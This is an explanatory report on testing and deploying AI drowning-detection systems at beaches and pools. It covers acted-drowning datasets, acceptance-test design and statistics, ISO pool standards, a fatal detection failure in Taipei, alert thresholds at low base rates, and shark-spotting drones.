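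Shiuuee and Rezaei (2019), in *A presentation of drowning detection system on coastal lines*, address a problem closer to the beach lifeguard's. Working for the police in Guilan, on Iran's Caspian coast, they removed the background from images of the sea and extracted features of each swimmer. They then used a very small neural network, with ten neurons in its two hidden layers, to identify those who were drowning, and report a precision of 94.46%.

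The abstract doesn't state who the drowning swimmers were, how many incidents there were or whether any were real. It also gives no recall. A system that sent 18 alerts, 17 of them correct, would have a precision of 94.4% even if it had missed another 83 drownings. The word "precision" may also be used loosely to mean accuracy. Either way, the two decimal places are no reason for a buyer to trust the figure, and it can't support a claim about how many casualties the system would find.

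Pool research has the same gaps on a larger scale. Of the 30 studies that Chepkorir and colleagues reviewed, five used real-world data, one used simulated data, and 24 didn't make clear whether their data were real, simulated or synthetic. Even the "real-world" data may not show anyone drowning, since the term could describe video of a volunteer acting in a public pool. Thirteen studies gave no sample size, and the others reported sizes from 17 samples to 8,572 images, so the number of independent incidents behind the results is unknown.

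The 17 studies that reported accuracy averaged 90.9%. Only ten studies reported recall, and one reported how long its system took to produce a result. One study tested its system under real operating conditions, and none tested on a second dataset. The only score of 100% came from a small study that used radio tags instead of cameras.

The reviewers rated 29 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias, using a checklist designed for medical prediction models. That standard is reasonable for a product that lifeguards will rely on, though it may be harsh for engineering prototypes.

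ResQvision is an Australian system for fixed beach cameras. In October 2024, its three developers said it was accurate enough to tell a swimmer in danger of drowning from one who is fine, and that it was ready for use that summer, according to Mitchell's *Life-saving technology could end beach drowning surge*. Two months later, one of them told SBS's *This world-first AI technology looks to save lives on Australian beaches* that the technology was "still evolving". SBS also reported that surf lifesavers would give feedback during a pilot at Bondi Beach to help refine it.

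Strong (2025), in *ResQVision offers hope as surf rescues soar*, reports that the Bondi trial took place but gives no results. None of the three articles includes recall, a false alert count or the number of people in trouble the system detected. Strong's description also suggests that the system may be doing an easier task than the developers' claim implies. It alerts first responders when swimmers are in high-risk zones or dangerous conditions, and a person then judges whether to act. This could be valuable on the unpatrolled beaches the developers have in mind, where nobody else may be watching. But unless the developers publish evidence that the system can pick out a drowning swimmer, it would be fairer to test it as a warning that swimmers are entering dangerous water.

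### The argument over acted drownings

Developers rely on actors because they can get little footage of real drownings. Song, Yao and colleagues staged drownings for *MS-YOLO* (2024) because they could find no public dataset of real ones. iTnews' *Smart shark-spotting drones could soon flag struggling swimmers*, on a plan to add distress recognition to Australian beach drones, reports that only a limited number of relevant behaviours have ever been captured. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens received 113 videos from experts around the world, but only 43 showed the whole event clearly enough to use. They also had to warn their viewers about the psychological effects of watching. Families may also object to a company training its product on footage of a relative's death.

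Acted distress also has advantages. The tester knows exactly when it began, so they can measure how long the system took to raise an alert. The same volunteer can tread water and then pretend to drown in the same spot, which allows a fairer comparison than a collection of internet videos. Researchers can also repeat the scene in glare or choppy water, which they can't do with a real emergency.

The objection to using actors is that they don't behave like real victims. They can breathe, they know help is close, and they act out what they have been told drowning looks like. Song and colleagues trained four volunteers to imitate three patterns from Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens' study: the instinctive drowning response, the ladder climb and the backward arm strokes. At most 28 of the 52 real victims in that study showed any of these. The dataset therefore leaves out victims who vanish without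 a struggle, who are also the hardest for a lifeguard to notice.

Four volunteers also can't represent everyone who drowns, however varied their builds. Of the 24 people whose drownings Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens timed, 14 were children or teenagers. Jalalifar and colleagues point out that because most victims are male, software could be 80% accurate and still protect no women. A supplier should be able to give separate results for children.

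The objection is strongest when a developer trains and tests on actors who followed the same instructions, because a high score then shows that the software recognises their acting. Acted panic may not look much like real panic. The objection is weaker for signs that don't depend on acting ability. For example, a volunteer floating face down looks much like an unconscious person from 50 metres up.

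Acted tests are therefore more useful for ruling out a bad system than for confirming a good one. Software that misses a volunteer splashing on cue is unlikely to detect a child who slips under quietly. Detecting the volunteer justifies a harder test but doesn't show that the software would detect the child.

Testing for false alerts doesn't require actors, because ordinary bathers can provide thousands of hours of real floating, diving and treading water. Some developers train software on normal swimming and have it flag whatever looks different. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Advancing Aquatic Safety* describes pool systems as looking for unusual movements or patterns. Training on normal swimming gets around the shortage of drowning videos, but the software may flag somebody doing handstands and miss a person who drowns while appearing to tread water.

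The few real recordings that exist are probably more useful for testing than for training, because a few examples add little to a training set but can reveal a serious failure. Rescue services could collect more. The four drones at Fuengirola carried out nine rescues in two months. If several towns kept the video from before each rescue, with legal safeguards and the swimmers' consent, they would soon have a better test set than most published studies used. They could run any supplier's software on it and check whether the alert came before the lifeguard noticed.

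## Run an acceptance test at the beach where the system will be used

A shared collection of rescue videos would let a service reject weak software cheaply, but it wouldn't show how the software performs with the service's own drone, video link and water. The service also needs an acceptance test, a trial at its own beach that the system must pass before anyone relies on it. The supplier gains from a pass, so somebody else should run the test and keep the results.

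### Define an incident and a time limit

The tester first decides what counts as one incident. A workable definition is one person in one continuous emergency. The system finds the incident only if it sends an alert about that person within the time limit. If a system sends 20 false alerts an hour at random and the limit is 45 seconds, an alert will arrive in time by chance in about 22% of drills, even if the software can't recognise distress at all. The tester should therefore check the position and picture in each alert against where the volunteer was.

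The time limit for an alert should be based on how soon the float must arrive, rather than on what the software can manage. In the sea tests by Seguin and colleagues, a drone took an average of 81 seconds to deliver a float in moderate seas. If a service wants the float to arrive within two minutes of the first sign of trouble, that leaves 39 seconds for the system to send an alert and a person to confirm it. If confirming takes 15 seconds, the system must send the alert within 24 seconds. A standard rescue without a drone took 179 seconds, so it would miss the two-minute target even with an instant alert.

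The clock starts when the volunteer begins to act or the manikin goes under. If it starts when the detector first marks the person, the result leaves out the delay before detection.

### Stage the emergencies

Most services will need both trained swimmers and manikins. Swimmers can act out a struggle, which is hard to do convincingly with a manikin. Manikins can stay under water or float face down for longer than a volunteer safely can, and child-sized ones can stand in for children, who shouldn't be asked to act out drowning. But a manikin soon cools or warms to the temperature of the sea, so it can't test a thermal camera.

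Every volunteer needs a safety swimmer nearby and an agreed signal that means the emergency is real. A rescue board beside each simulated casualty would let anyone watching the video recognize the drill, so some volunteers who are swimming normally should have one beside them too. Between drills, the same volunteers should tread water, float and dive.

The tester runs a full set of drills in each viewing condition common at the beach, such as calm water, waves, glare and crowds. The drone should fly as it would on a normal day. From a height of 50 metres, the wide-angle camera in the earlier examples covers about 90 metres of sea. If the drone patrols at five metres a second, a swimmer who stays in one place is in view for at most 18 seconds. Software that waits for 20 seconds of stillness would never send an alert on that patrol, although it might do well in a demonstration where the drone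 hovers.

Drills should therefore start at random points in the patrol, including when the drone is at the other end of the beach. It helps to report recall per incident both for all drills and for only those in which the casualty was in view long enough for the software to assess. If only the first figure is low, the service needs a different flight plan or another drone, and better software won't help much.

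### Hide the timing, then run in shadow mode

Someone outside the watch team draws the times and places of the drills at random, and tells only the volunteers and the safety crew. The pilot must not know the schedule, because a pilot who expects a casualty may linger over the right spot. The person checking alerts and the supplier's staff should not know it either. More volunteers should enter the water than the drills require, and some sessions should have no drills. The supplier also fixes the software version and settings before the first drill, and any later change means restarting the test.

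Drills measure misses well, but false alerts have to be counted while ordinary bathers are in the water. To count them, the service runs the system in shadow mode, in which the software analyses live video on normal days and logs its alerts without showing them to rescuers. Lifeguards work as usual, so their records provide an independent check. One person outside the lifeguard team should still review each alert as it arrives and pass on any that seem genuine, so that the test does not withhold a warning about a real drowning.

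Shadow mode has to include busy weekends, or the count of false alerts will be too low. It also has to run long enough to give a reliable rate. If the system sends 20 false alerts in 100 hours, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 31 per 100 hours. Even 30 hours without a false alert would be compatible with one every ten hours. Lifeguards never see the alerts in shadow mode, so the service needs further drills with the alerts switched on to find out whether anyone responds in time.

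For each drill, the tester records the same details as in the baseline drills, plus whether the system sent an alert, how long the alert took and whether the casualty was in view. The pass mark must be set in writing before anyone looks at these records. It should include the recall required in each condition, the time limit and the highest acceptable rate of false alerts. The grounds for voiding a drill, such as the volunteer drifting out of position, should be set in writing at the same time. Whoever decides whether a drill is void shouldn't know whether the system sent an alert.

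### How many drills it takes

If the system finds every casualty in 30 independent drills, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, using a 95% upper bound. A system with miss rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of finding every casualty in n independent drills. The upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

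The service needs 59 drills without a miss to show recall of at least 95%, since a system with exactly 95% recall would have just under a 5% chance of detecting every case (0.95^59). The table gives the number of drills for other targets and for tests that allow one or two misses.

| Misses allowed | Drills to show at least 80% recall | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
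| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

One miss in 59 drills raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 5% to 7.8%, so the test shows recall of only about 92% or better. The service can't make up for a miss by extending the test to 93 drills, and to 124 if there is a second miss, because a system with a true recall of exactly 95% would pass the extended test about 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the original one. The service therefore has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing.

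A strict test also rejects some good systems. Software that finds 99% of casualties has only a 55% chance of passing 59 drills without a miss. Allowing two misses in 124 drills raises that chance to 87%, but takes about twice the work.

Testing four viewing conditions separately takes 4 × 59 = 236 drills, or about 40 hours at six an hour. Splitting 59 drills among the four would leave about 15 in each, and even if the system missed none of those 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. If 236 drills are too many, the service can aim to show 90% recall in each condition, which takes 116 drills in total. A recall of 90% may be enough for a system that only supplements a full lifeguard watch, particularly if the lifeguards' baseline is well below that.

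All these numbers assume independent drills. If the 500 frames of a swimmer in view for 20 seconds were counted as separate drills, the 3/n rule would suggest a miss rate of at most 0.6%, even though the frames all show one person. A rough correction for this is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of observations per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.9, those 500 frames are worth about 1.1 independent trials.

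Repeated drills with the same volunteer have a milder version of this problem. If ten volunteers each act out six emergencies and ρ is 0.3, the 60 drills provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of about 12%. ρ can't be estimated from a test without any misses, so the best protection is to use many different people on several days.

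### The pool standard and its draft companion

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for camera-based drowning detection in pools, ISO 20380, *Public swimming pools* (2017). ISO reviewed it in 2023, and this first edition is still current. It requires a system to send an alert within a fixed time of no more than 15 seconds, detect at least 80% of test casualties, and average no more than five false alarms a day in each pool.

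Timing starts only once the casualty is lying still on the bottom. The standard defines a detection as recognising a stationary solid mass there, whether a person or an object, so an alert about a sunken kitbag would count as correct. According to its introduction, these systems may also not detect somebody floating at or just below the surface.

ukactive's *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a report from the British trade body for gyms and leisure centres, describes the test in detail. A swimmer first stands still at five places in shallow water, and the system may send an alert at no more than two of them. Testers then pull a manikin in a dark swimsuit from square to square of a grid covering the empty pool. At each square, the alert must come within two seconds either side of the system's fixed time.

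In 2019, ukactive ran this test on four installed systems from different makers. An alert came within the two-second margin at 89 of the 192 positions tested (46%), and none of the four systems reached the 80% pass mark. Many alerts failed because they came too early, which would not harm a casualty. With a five-second margin, the combined result rises to 80%. Because the choice of margin can change a fail to a pass, a supplier who sets it after the test has an incentive to choose one that gives a pass.

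ukactive repeated a shorter version with at least ten people swimming. The share of manikins found within 30 seconds hardly changed, from 84% to 81%, but the share found within 15 seconds fell from 70% to 41%. A tester who recorded only whether an alert came would have overlooked most of that difference. With a more lifelike, child-sized manikin, the share found within 30 seconds also fell, from 85% in an empty pool to 66% among swimmers.

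The 2019 German guideline DGfdB R 94.15 addresses some of these weaknesses. As ukactive describes it, operators test with bathers in the pool, dress the manikin or volunteer to blend in with the background, and require 90% recall. The guideline allows the software more time than the ISO standard does.

ISO is also drafting a standard for systems that recognise trouble before the casualty reaches the bottom. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), numbered ISO/DIS 20288, tests three behaviours:

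- struggling, with the head going under at least three times in 45 seconds
- sinking without a struggle and staying under for 30 seconds
- floating face down without moving

The draft ISO standard requires an alert for a struggling swimmer within 45 seconds, with five seconds' tolerance. A system must find 80% of casualties overall and 60% for each behaviour, and it may send up to 15 false alerts a day in each pool. The draft was out for voting in February 2026, so a buyer should check whether the final version differs.

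The draft is much closer to what a beach service needs, and its scope includes marked swimming areas in lakes and rivers. But meeting its pass mark is weak evidence of reliability on its own. The example test form divides a 25-by-15-metre pool into 24 squares, with one drill in each. A system that detects 20 of the 24 would pass, yet its true recall could be as low as 66%. The draft also requires the struggling casualty to stay within two metres, a distance that a swimmer drifting at half a metre a second covers in four seconds.

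### What carries over to a drone over the sea

Both ISO tests are designed for fixed equipment. A supplier who advertises a drone as meeting ISO 20380 is citing a test for pools. If the supplier knows of a standard written for drones, the service should ask for its number and test method. Several of the pool requirements are still worth adapting.

| Requirement in ISO 20380 | Version for a drone over the sea |
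|---|---|
| Fixed alert time of 15 seconds or less | A time limit that starts with the emergency and keeps running while the drone is elsewhere |
| A drawing of the areas covered | A map of how often, and for how long, each stretch of water is in view |
| A manikin in every square of a grid | Drills along the whole patrol route and at several distances from shore |
| Position accurate to within two metres | Position error measured in flight, with the camera at its usual tilt |
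| A test on site before the system goes live | The same, with the drone, video link and screens the service will use |

Placing a manikin on the bottom of an empty pool is the part of the test that transfers worst to a beach. At many beaches, a drone couldn't see a manikin on the seabed, and detecting one wouldn't show that the system can recognize struggling swimmers or work with waves and crowds.

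### A death in a corner of the pool

In June 2026, Taipei's city council questioned officials about the death of an 83-year-old man in the pool at the Da'an Sports Center, which had introduced AI drowning detection during a 2023 refurbishment. According to ETtoday's *大安運動中心泳池「男躺池底溺斃」！體育局：AI偵測不到角落* (2026), another swimmer noticed a dark shape on the bottom before a lifeguard dived in, and the city's sports department said the AI couldn't detect anything in that corner of the pool. SETN's *砸錢裝AI防溺竟死角未叫！83歲翁溺水亡 議員轟：科技變奪命陷阱* (2026) reports that the mayor ordered the department to fix the blind spots and told lifeguards not to rely too much on their screens.

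The cause is less certain than that explanation suggests. OECD's *AI Drowning Detection System Fails at Taipei Sports Center, Leading to Fatality* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives two reasons for the missing alert: the man was in a blind spot, and his movements didn't meet the system's criteria. Fixing the blind spot would require another camera, while fixing the criteria would require different software. Stored video and a full log are the best way to tell the two causes apart.

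A test could have exposed a weak corner in advance. ukactive added the four corners to its tests with swimmers because the ISO procedure doesn't test them separately. The systems found only 9 of 16 manikins there within 30 seconds. With the child-sized manikin, they found 25 of 64. At a beach, the equivalents are the water beside a pier or groyne and the two ends of the patrol, so those places need their own drills.

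In an older case from London, a woman had an epileptic seizure while swimming at a gym and died the next day. Staff monitored the pool cameras without automatic detection. Camden New Journal's *Coroner hears of CCTV ‘blind spots' in leisure centre pool deaths* reports that the inquest jury named inadequate supervision and observation of the monitors as the main contributing factor, and a broken camera that left part of the pool out of view as another. A drone service likewise needs someone who will notice when a camera fails and know what to do about it.

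Inquests can also push services towards this technology. After a seven-year-old boy died at a public pool in Whanganui, New Zealand, the coroner recommended both AI drowning detection and an extra lifeguard at all times, according to RNZ (2025).

### Keep testing in service

ISO 20380 requires staff to test the system with a manikin every day before opening and to repeat the full test every six months. ukactive found that staff at some pools could not remember anyone running the full test, and it had to drop a planned analysis of past results because so few records existed. A beach service can put a floating manikin in the water before the first flight and check that the alert reaches the lifeguard's device. This drill will reveal a disconnected screen or a muted phone, though a single drill provides almost no information about recall.

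Any change to the software, camera, flying height or video settings can alter the results. After a software update, the service can run its recorded drills through the new version and review the incidents where the two versions disagree. If the new version finds seven casualties that the old one missed but misses six that the old one found, the overall detection rate barely changes, but those six may all be in glare. The service should withhold some recordings from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the software to them. Replaying old video can't test a new camera or a different compression setting, so those changes need new drills.

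The system's log doesn't show its misses, because a miss triggers no alert. The search for misses has to start with rescue records, ambulance calls and lifeguards' notes. Someone then compares each incident's time and place with the log and the stored video.

| What the records show | What to look into |
|---|---|
| An alert came before anyone noticed | Whether the response was fast enough |
| An alert came after somebody noticed | Delays in the software or the video link |
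| No alert, but the person was in view | The detector, the tracking or distress recognition |
| No alert, and the person was out of view | The patrol route |
| No alert, and the system was down | Faults, battery changes and the fallback |

The drone, the log and the lifeguards' radios need synchronised clocks, or a one-minute error could make a late alert look early. The fairest estimate of recall uses only incidents that people noticed without help from the system. If lifeguards noticed 20 emergencies themselves and the system sent an alert in time for 12 of them, its recall per incident was 60%. Counting emergencies that only the system detected would inflate the figure, because emergencies that both the system and people missed are not in the records.

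At Fuengirola's rate of nine rescues in two months, it would take about 13 months of summer flying to reach 59 real incidents, so staged drills have to continue after the system goes live.

A lost video link is dangerous because a frozen picture of calm water looks much like a live one. The screen should show the age of the latest frame, and the system should sound a fault warning when the video stops. ISO's draft requires a system to notify its users when it isn't working, and a tester can check this by cutting the link during a drill. The tester should also check whether the tracker starts afresh when the video returns, because that would reset the timer for a swimmer who had already been still for 15 seconds.

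Battery changes leave predictable gaps. If a drone flies for 25 minutes and then spends five on the ground, a randomly timed emergency has a one-in-six chance of starting with no camera overhead. A second drone can cover the gap by taking off before the first one lands. With only one drone, the pilot can at least announce each landing so that lifeguards know they are the only ones watching the water.

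ukactive's *Guidance for Automated Monitoring and Detection systems* (2025) advises pools to put the arrangements for a system failure in their emergency plan and to train staff in what to do when screens, watches, the network or the server fail. A beach needs the same plan for wind, rain and a grounded drone. It should name who takes over the watch and how quickly, and when to shrink the bathing area or close it. If the service has cut its lifeguard numbers because of the drone, the plan also has to say where the missing lifeguards will come from. The acceptance test should include at least one unannounced shutdown, with the tester timing how long it takes before somebody is watching every part of the water again.

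## Set the alert threshold for rare emergencies

A system can pass every drill in an acceptance test and still send mostly false alerts once deployed, because emergencies are much rarer in real use than in the test. A rescue service therefore has to choose a confidence threshold that accounts for its own base rate, which is how often real emergencies occur in the footage it monitors.

### Why most alerts are false

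In June and July 2026, Fuengirola's drones carried out nine rescues or assists in 384 flight hours, a rough base rate of one emergency per 43 hours. Bryant doesn't credit software with finding any of them, so the figures don't measure how well software detects emergencies.

Suppose a system monitors all 384 hours, detects 90% of emergencies and sends one false alert per hour. It would find about eight of the nine emergencies and send 384 false alerts, so only about 2% of its 392 alerts would be true.

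The precision of a system's alerts is bR ÷ (bR + f), where b is the number of emergencies per hour, R is the recall and f is the number of false alerts per hour. The table applies this formula to Fuengirola's base rate, with recall fixed at 90%.

| False alert rate | False alerts in 384 hours | Precision (of alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 3,840 | 0.2% |
| 1 an hour | 384 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 hours | 38 | 17% |
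| 1 in 47 hours | 8 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 4 | 68% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. At one false alert per hour, finding all nine emergencies would raise it only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

Software that is right about 99.9% of safe swimmers would still send 18 false alerts an hour if it judged 50 swimmers every ten seconds, because it would make 18,000 judgements an hour. To send only one false alert in 47 hours, it could be wrong about a safe swimmer just once in roughly 850,000 judgements. In practice the target is less strict, because software tends to repeat the same mistake about the same swimmer and can merge the repeats into one alert.

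Nine incidents are too few to estimate the base rate accurately. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one incident per 22 hours to one per 93 hours, which would put precision between 1% and 4%. The pilots may also have flown to some of these swimmers after someone else raised the alarm. If so, emergencies are rarer in ordinary patrol footage than in this sample.

A more generous estimate doesn't change the conclusion. Fuengirola's whole lifeguard service, which works from 11am to 8pm, recorded 46 water rescues or other water-based operations in the same two months, or about 549 hours of service. Even if all 46 were real emergencies and a system watched the entire beach the whole time, one false alert per hour would keep its precision below 8%.

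The definition of a true alert matters more. The same service made 3,390 preventive interventions, about six an hour. If the system also flagged a tenth of those situations and the service counted these alerts as correct, precision would rise from 7% to 41% with the same number of false alerts. Lifeguards may well want such warnings, but a supplier who includes them should report them separately from emergencies.

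Suppliers tend to advertise how much a system finds. For example, *Do AI Drowning Detection Systems Work in Crowded Pools?*, a page by the pool-camera maker Lynxight, cites a "validated effectiveness of 95%" published by the company Fluidra. That percentage doesn't show how many alerts will be false, so a buyer also needs to know how many false alerts occurred in live use, and over how many hours of operation.

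The ISO pool standards at least limit false alarms. The current standard allows an average of five a day, and the draft allows 15, or about 1.7 an hour over a nine-hour day. At Fuengirola's base rate, a system with 90% recall would have a precision of about 1% at the draft's limit and about 4% at the current one.

### Require several seconds of agreement

The usual way to cut false alerts is to make the software wait until signs of distress have lasted several seconds. Requiring a few consecutive frames to agree achieves little, because a patch of foam looks much the same in all of them. The wait therefore has to be set in seconds, based on how long false signs usually last.

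Suppose the software checks each swimmer once a second. False signs of distress appear 100 times an hour, and each has a 70% chance of lasting another second. Signs of distress are visible in 90% of checks on a real casualty, and waves hide them in the rest. The last column uses the 24-second limit worked out earlier for a drone that must deliver a float within two minutes. The other inputs are invented, but that limit is based partly on measured flight times.

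| Unbroken agreement required | False alerts per hour | Average time to alert for a real casualty | Casualties with an alert within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 1 second | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 24 | 7 seconds | More than 99% |
| 10 seconds | 4 | 19 seconds | 78% |
| 15 seconds | 0.7 | 39 seconds | 39% |
| 20 seconds | 0.1 | 72 seconds | 17% |

Raising the alert timer from one second to five is worthwhile because it removes three-quarters of the false alerts and delays real ones by only about six seconds. Beyond five seconds, the delay grows much faster than the timer setting, because every wave that hides the casualty restarts the count. A setting that a supplier calls "a 20-second delay" may delay alerts by more than a minute on average.

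Allowing gaps solves much of this problem. If the software sends an alert when it detects the signs in any eight of the last ten checks, 93% of casualties in this example trigger one within ten seconds, compared with only 35% if it requires ten detections in a row. False alerts rise from four an hour to about eight, assuming that a false sign doesn't come back once it has gone.

Waiting before sending an alert works well against foam and glints but badly against harmless behaviour that lasts. Someone floating on their back for five minutes will outlast any timer short enough to be useful. A person has to look, or the drone has to get a better view, to rule out a false alert like this.

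### When a response is worth its cost

A system with low precision can still be useful. Whether a 2% chance of a real emergency justifies a response depends on the resources the response requires.

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, B the benefit of responding to a real emergency and C the cost of responding to a false alert. A service should respond when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, so the service should respond when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

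This rule depends only on the ratio of B to C, so a service can use it without putting a price on a life. The service can decide how many wasted responses it would accept to make one that was needed. If that number is N, then B is N times C, and the threshold is 1 ÷ (N + 1).

The benefit of responding to an alert is the difference the response makes, which is less than the full value of a rescue. It shrinks if a lifeguard has probably already noticed the emergency or if help can't arrive in time. The downside is that responding takes rescuers away from whatever they would otherwise be doing, and false alerts also make them trust later alerts less.

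| Response | What a false alert costs | Wasted responses accepted for one that was needed (invented) | Respond if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at the screen | A few seconds of attention | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send the drone down for a closer look | A minute or so without a view of the rest of the beach, and some annoyed bathers | 30 | 3% |
| Launch a boat | Several minutes with fewer lifeguards on the beach, and a boat among swimmers | 9 | 10% |

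These thresholds differ a hundredfold although the possible emergency is the same. An average alert in the Fuengirola example has a 2% chance of being real, which justifies a glance but not moving the drone or launching a boat. A service that allows only one response, such as a siren, has to set its confidence threshold high enough to justify that response, and it will miss emergencies that someone could have caught with a glance.

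Some fixed-camera products already use the first alert to prompt someone to look. SightBit's beach system warns lifeguards by flashing boxes around people and hazards on their screen, according to VentureBeat's *Sightbit deploys AI on beaches to help lifeguards spot distressed swimmers*. DesignTAXI's *No Lifeguard Around?* describes a home-pool device that sends the owner a phone notification with live video and sounds alarms, then sounds a louder one if somebody stays motionless for more than 15 seconds.

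Each check also changes the chance that the alert is real. Suppose an operator glances at the screen, keeps 90% of the real emergencies, and dismisses 90% of the false alerts. The drone then descends for a closer view of the remaining alerts, and this second check keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real emergencies left | False alerts left | Chance that an alert is real |
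|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8.1 | 384 | 2% |
| After a glance | 7.3 | 38 | 16% |
| After a descent | 6.9 | 4 | 64% |

Over two months, the service would make 392 glances, 46 descents and 11 boat launches. Rescuers would launch for about seven of the nine real emergencies. The software would detect eight, but each check would also wrongly dismiss some real cases.

An alert the operator has dismissed still has about a 0.2% chance of being real. This is twice the threshold for a glance, so the operator should look at that swimmer again a few seconds later. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the operator sees the same video as the software, and both may miss a casualty who looks like a relaxed floater.

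Checking takes time, and the delay can matter more than a wasted launch. In this example, the chance of a real emergency after a glance is 16%, already above the 10% threshold for launching a boat. The service still has to decide whether to launch immediately or wait for the drone to descend.

On a scale where a false launch loses 1 unit, an immediate launch to a real emergency gains 9. If waiting for the drone loses 10% of that benefit, a launch after the check gains 0.95 × 0.9 × 9, or 7.7 units on average, which is 1.3 less than an immediate launch. When the alert is false, the check saves 0.9 units. If p is the chance that the alert is real, launching immediately is better only when p × 1.3 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.9. This requires a chance above 41%, so at 16% the drone should look first.

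If the swimmer has gone under and waiting would lose 60% of the benefit, the same calculation gives a threshold of 14%. The boat should therefore leave while the drone is still descending, and the crew can turn back if the swimmer is fine. A rescue service can write this into its procedures as a simple rule, such as not waiting for a closer look when a swimmer has disappeared.

### Shark alerts in New South Wales

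Shark patrols in New South Wales, Australia, show how much harder it is to use AI when the response is expensive. The software there is designed to detect animals, so its accuracy figures don't apply to detecting swimmers, but the same rule applies to deciding when to act.

The University of Technology Sydney reports 90% accuracy for SharkSpotter, the drone software it developed with The Ripper Group. The software has to distinguish sharks from 16 other categories of marine life, including dolphins and rays. A person on the beach then decides whether to keep watching the shark or sound an alarm. The developer reported the 90% figure without a count of false alerts per hour.

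UTS also credits SharkSpotter with saving two lives in its first year. In the rescue it describes, a lifeguard noticed two swimmers caught in a rip current, and a drone brought them a float in 70 seconds. UTS estimates that rescuers from the beach would have needed six or seven minutes. The rescue is good evidence for the drone and its float, but not for the detector, since a lifeguard noticed the swimmers.

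Later tests produced weaker results. In *How shoring up drones with artificial intelligence helps surf lifesavers spot sharks*, Purcell and Butcher (2022) write that earlier systems had reported accuracies above 90% but struggle in conditions unlike their training footage. They tested their own detector on video from other times of year and different-looking beaches. It identified dangerous sharks 80% of the time, counted per frame. Drone pilots are generally right about 60% of the time in reasonable conditions.

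Purcell and Butcher's software sometimes mistook seaweed for sharks. They found these errors easy to remove by showing the software scenes of empty ocean from each beach. A swimmer-detection service could try something similar with footage of its own buoys, rocks and breaking waves. Purcell and Butcher considered the AI mature enough to use on patrol if people kept monitoring and updating it.

Nearly four years later, people were still identifying the sharks. Surf Life Saving NSW, which runs the patrols, was still looking for an AI system with acceptable accuracy, its chief executive, Steven Pearce, said in Coogee News' *AI Shark Detection Could Shape Beach Safety At Coogee* (16 June 2026). The article appeared three days after a great white shark critically injured a swimmer at Coogee in Sydney. If the software mistook dolphins or less dangerous sharks for dangerous sharks, lifesavers might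 have to evacuate the beach repeatedly.

The scale of the patrols helps explain the caution. The NSW Government says its drones flew 11,000 hours in one year. At that rate, one false alert per hour would mean 11,000 a year, or about 30 a day. The public wouldn't tolerate that many beach evacuations for long, but pilots could check every alert on screen in about 31 hours a year if each check took ten seconds.

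Drone pilots already use separate thresholds for noticing a shark and clearing the water. Southern Cross University reports that pilots spotted 350 sharks between October 2018 and April 2019 and evacuated beaches 48 times, or about once for every seven sharks. *The Relative Abundance and Occurrence of Sharks off Ocean Beaches* describes several unnecessary evacuations caused by guitarfish, harmless animals that people watching live drone video commonly mistake for white sharks.

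Even correct alerts can disrupt beach use. In July 2026, a shark sighting closed Sydney's Dee Why Beach for an hour, and the beach closed again soon after it reopened, according to CTV News' *Drones spot sharks 73 times in two days off Sydney beaches*. A surf instructor there expected more closures and was adding skateboarding lessons in a nearby car park. UNSW (2026) predicts that expanded drone patrols will cause a surge in sightings and precautionary closures, and notes that more sightings don't necessarily mean more sharks.

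The NSW Government still plans to trial at least two new AI systems over the summer, according to its announcement *Major boost to shark-spotting drones to improve beach safety*, also from June 2026. These systems should be most useful if an alert first prompts a pilot to look, and the decision to evacuate waits until somebody has identified the animal.

The difficulty with shark software is only weak evidence against drowning alerts. A shark may threaten everyone in the water, so the obvious response is to get everyone out, whereas a drowning alert concerns one person and the first response can be a glance at them. But a struggling swimmer may have less than two minutes, while a pilot may be able to follow a distant shark for several minutes before deciding.

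### Turn confidence scores into responses

To apply the rule, a service needs to know the chance that an alert with a given confidence score is real. This chance isn't the same as the score, but the service can estimate it from drills, which show what scores real emergencies are likely to get, and from shadow mode, which shows how often ordinary bathers get the same scores.

In this invented example, the service groups alerts by their highest score. 15% of drills produced an alert in the first row's score range. With one emergency every 43 hours, the service should expect about 0.0035 true alerts and 0.8 false ones per hour in that range, so the chance that an alert is real is about 0.4%.

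| Highest confidence score | Share of drills | False alerts per hour in shadow mode | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 35% | 0.18 | 4% |
| Above 0.9 | 40% | 0.02 | 32% |

The remaining 10% of drills produced no alert. This is the same system as before, with 90% recall and one false alert per hour. Its precision averages 2% but varies widely between groups of alerts. Alerts in the lowest group justify only a glance, while those in the middle group justify sending the drone down. Alerts in the top group are likely enough to be real that a boat crew should get ready while the operator looks.

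The averages can also lead a service to set the threshold too high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would remove 80% of the false alerts and increase precision from 2% to 8%, but the system would also stop sending alerts for 15 in every 100 emergencies. Each discarded alert had a 0.4% chance of being real, four times the probability that justifies a glance. The lower setting is therefore better as long as the operator has time to look at every alert, which should be easy at one false alert per hour. At 100 an hour, with five seconds for each, the operator would spend about 14% of the time on false alerts and look less carefully at everything else.

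A service's estimate for the top group will be imprecise, because at 0.02 false alerts per hour, 100 hours of shadow mode would produce about two and might by chance produce none. Choosing the boundaries after looking at the results also makes them seem better than they are. A shark-detection trial described by Surf Life Saving NSW avoided this problem by using data from the first weeks to improve the software, then testing it blind on new data against expert observers. A beach service can likewise choose its thresholds using half of its drills and shadow-mode days and check them on the other half.

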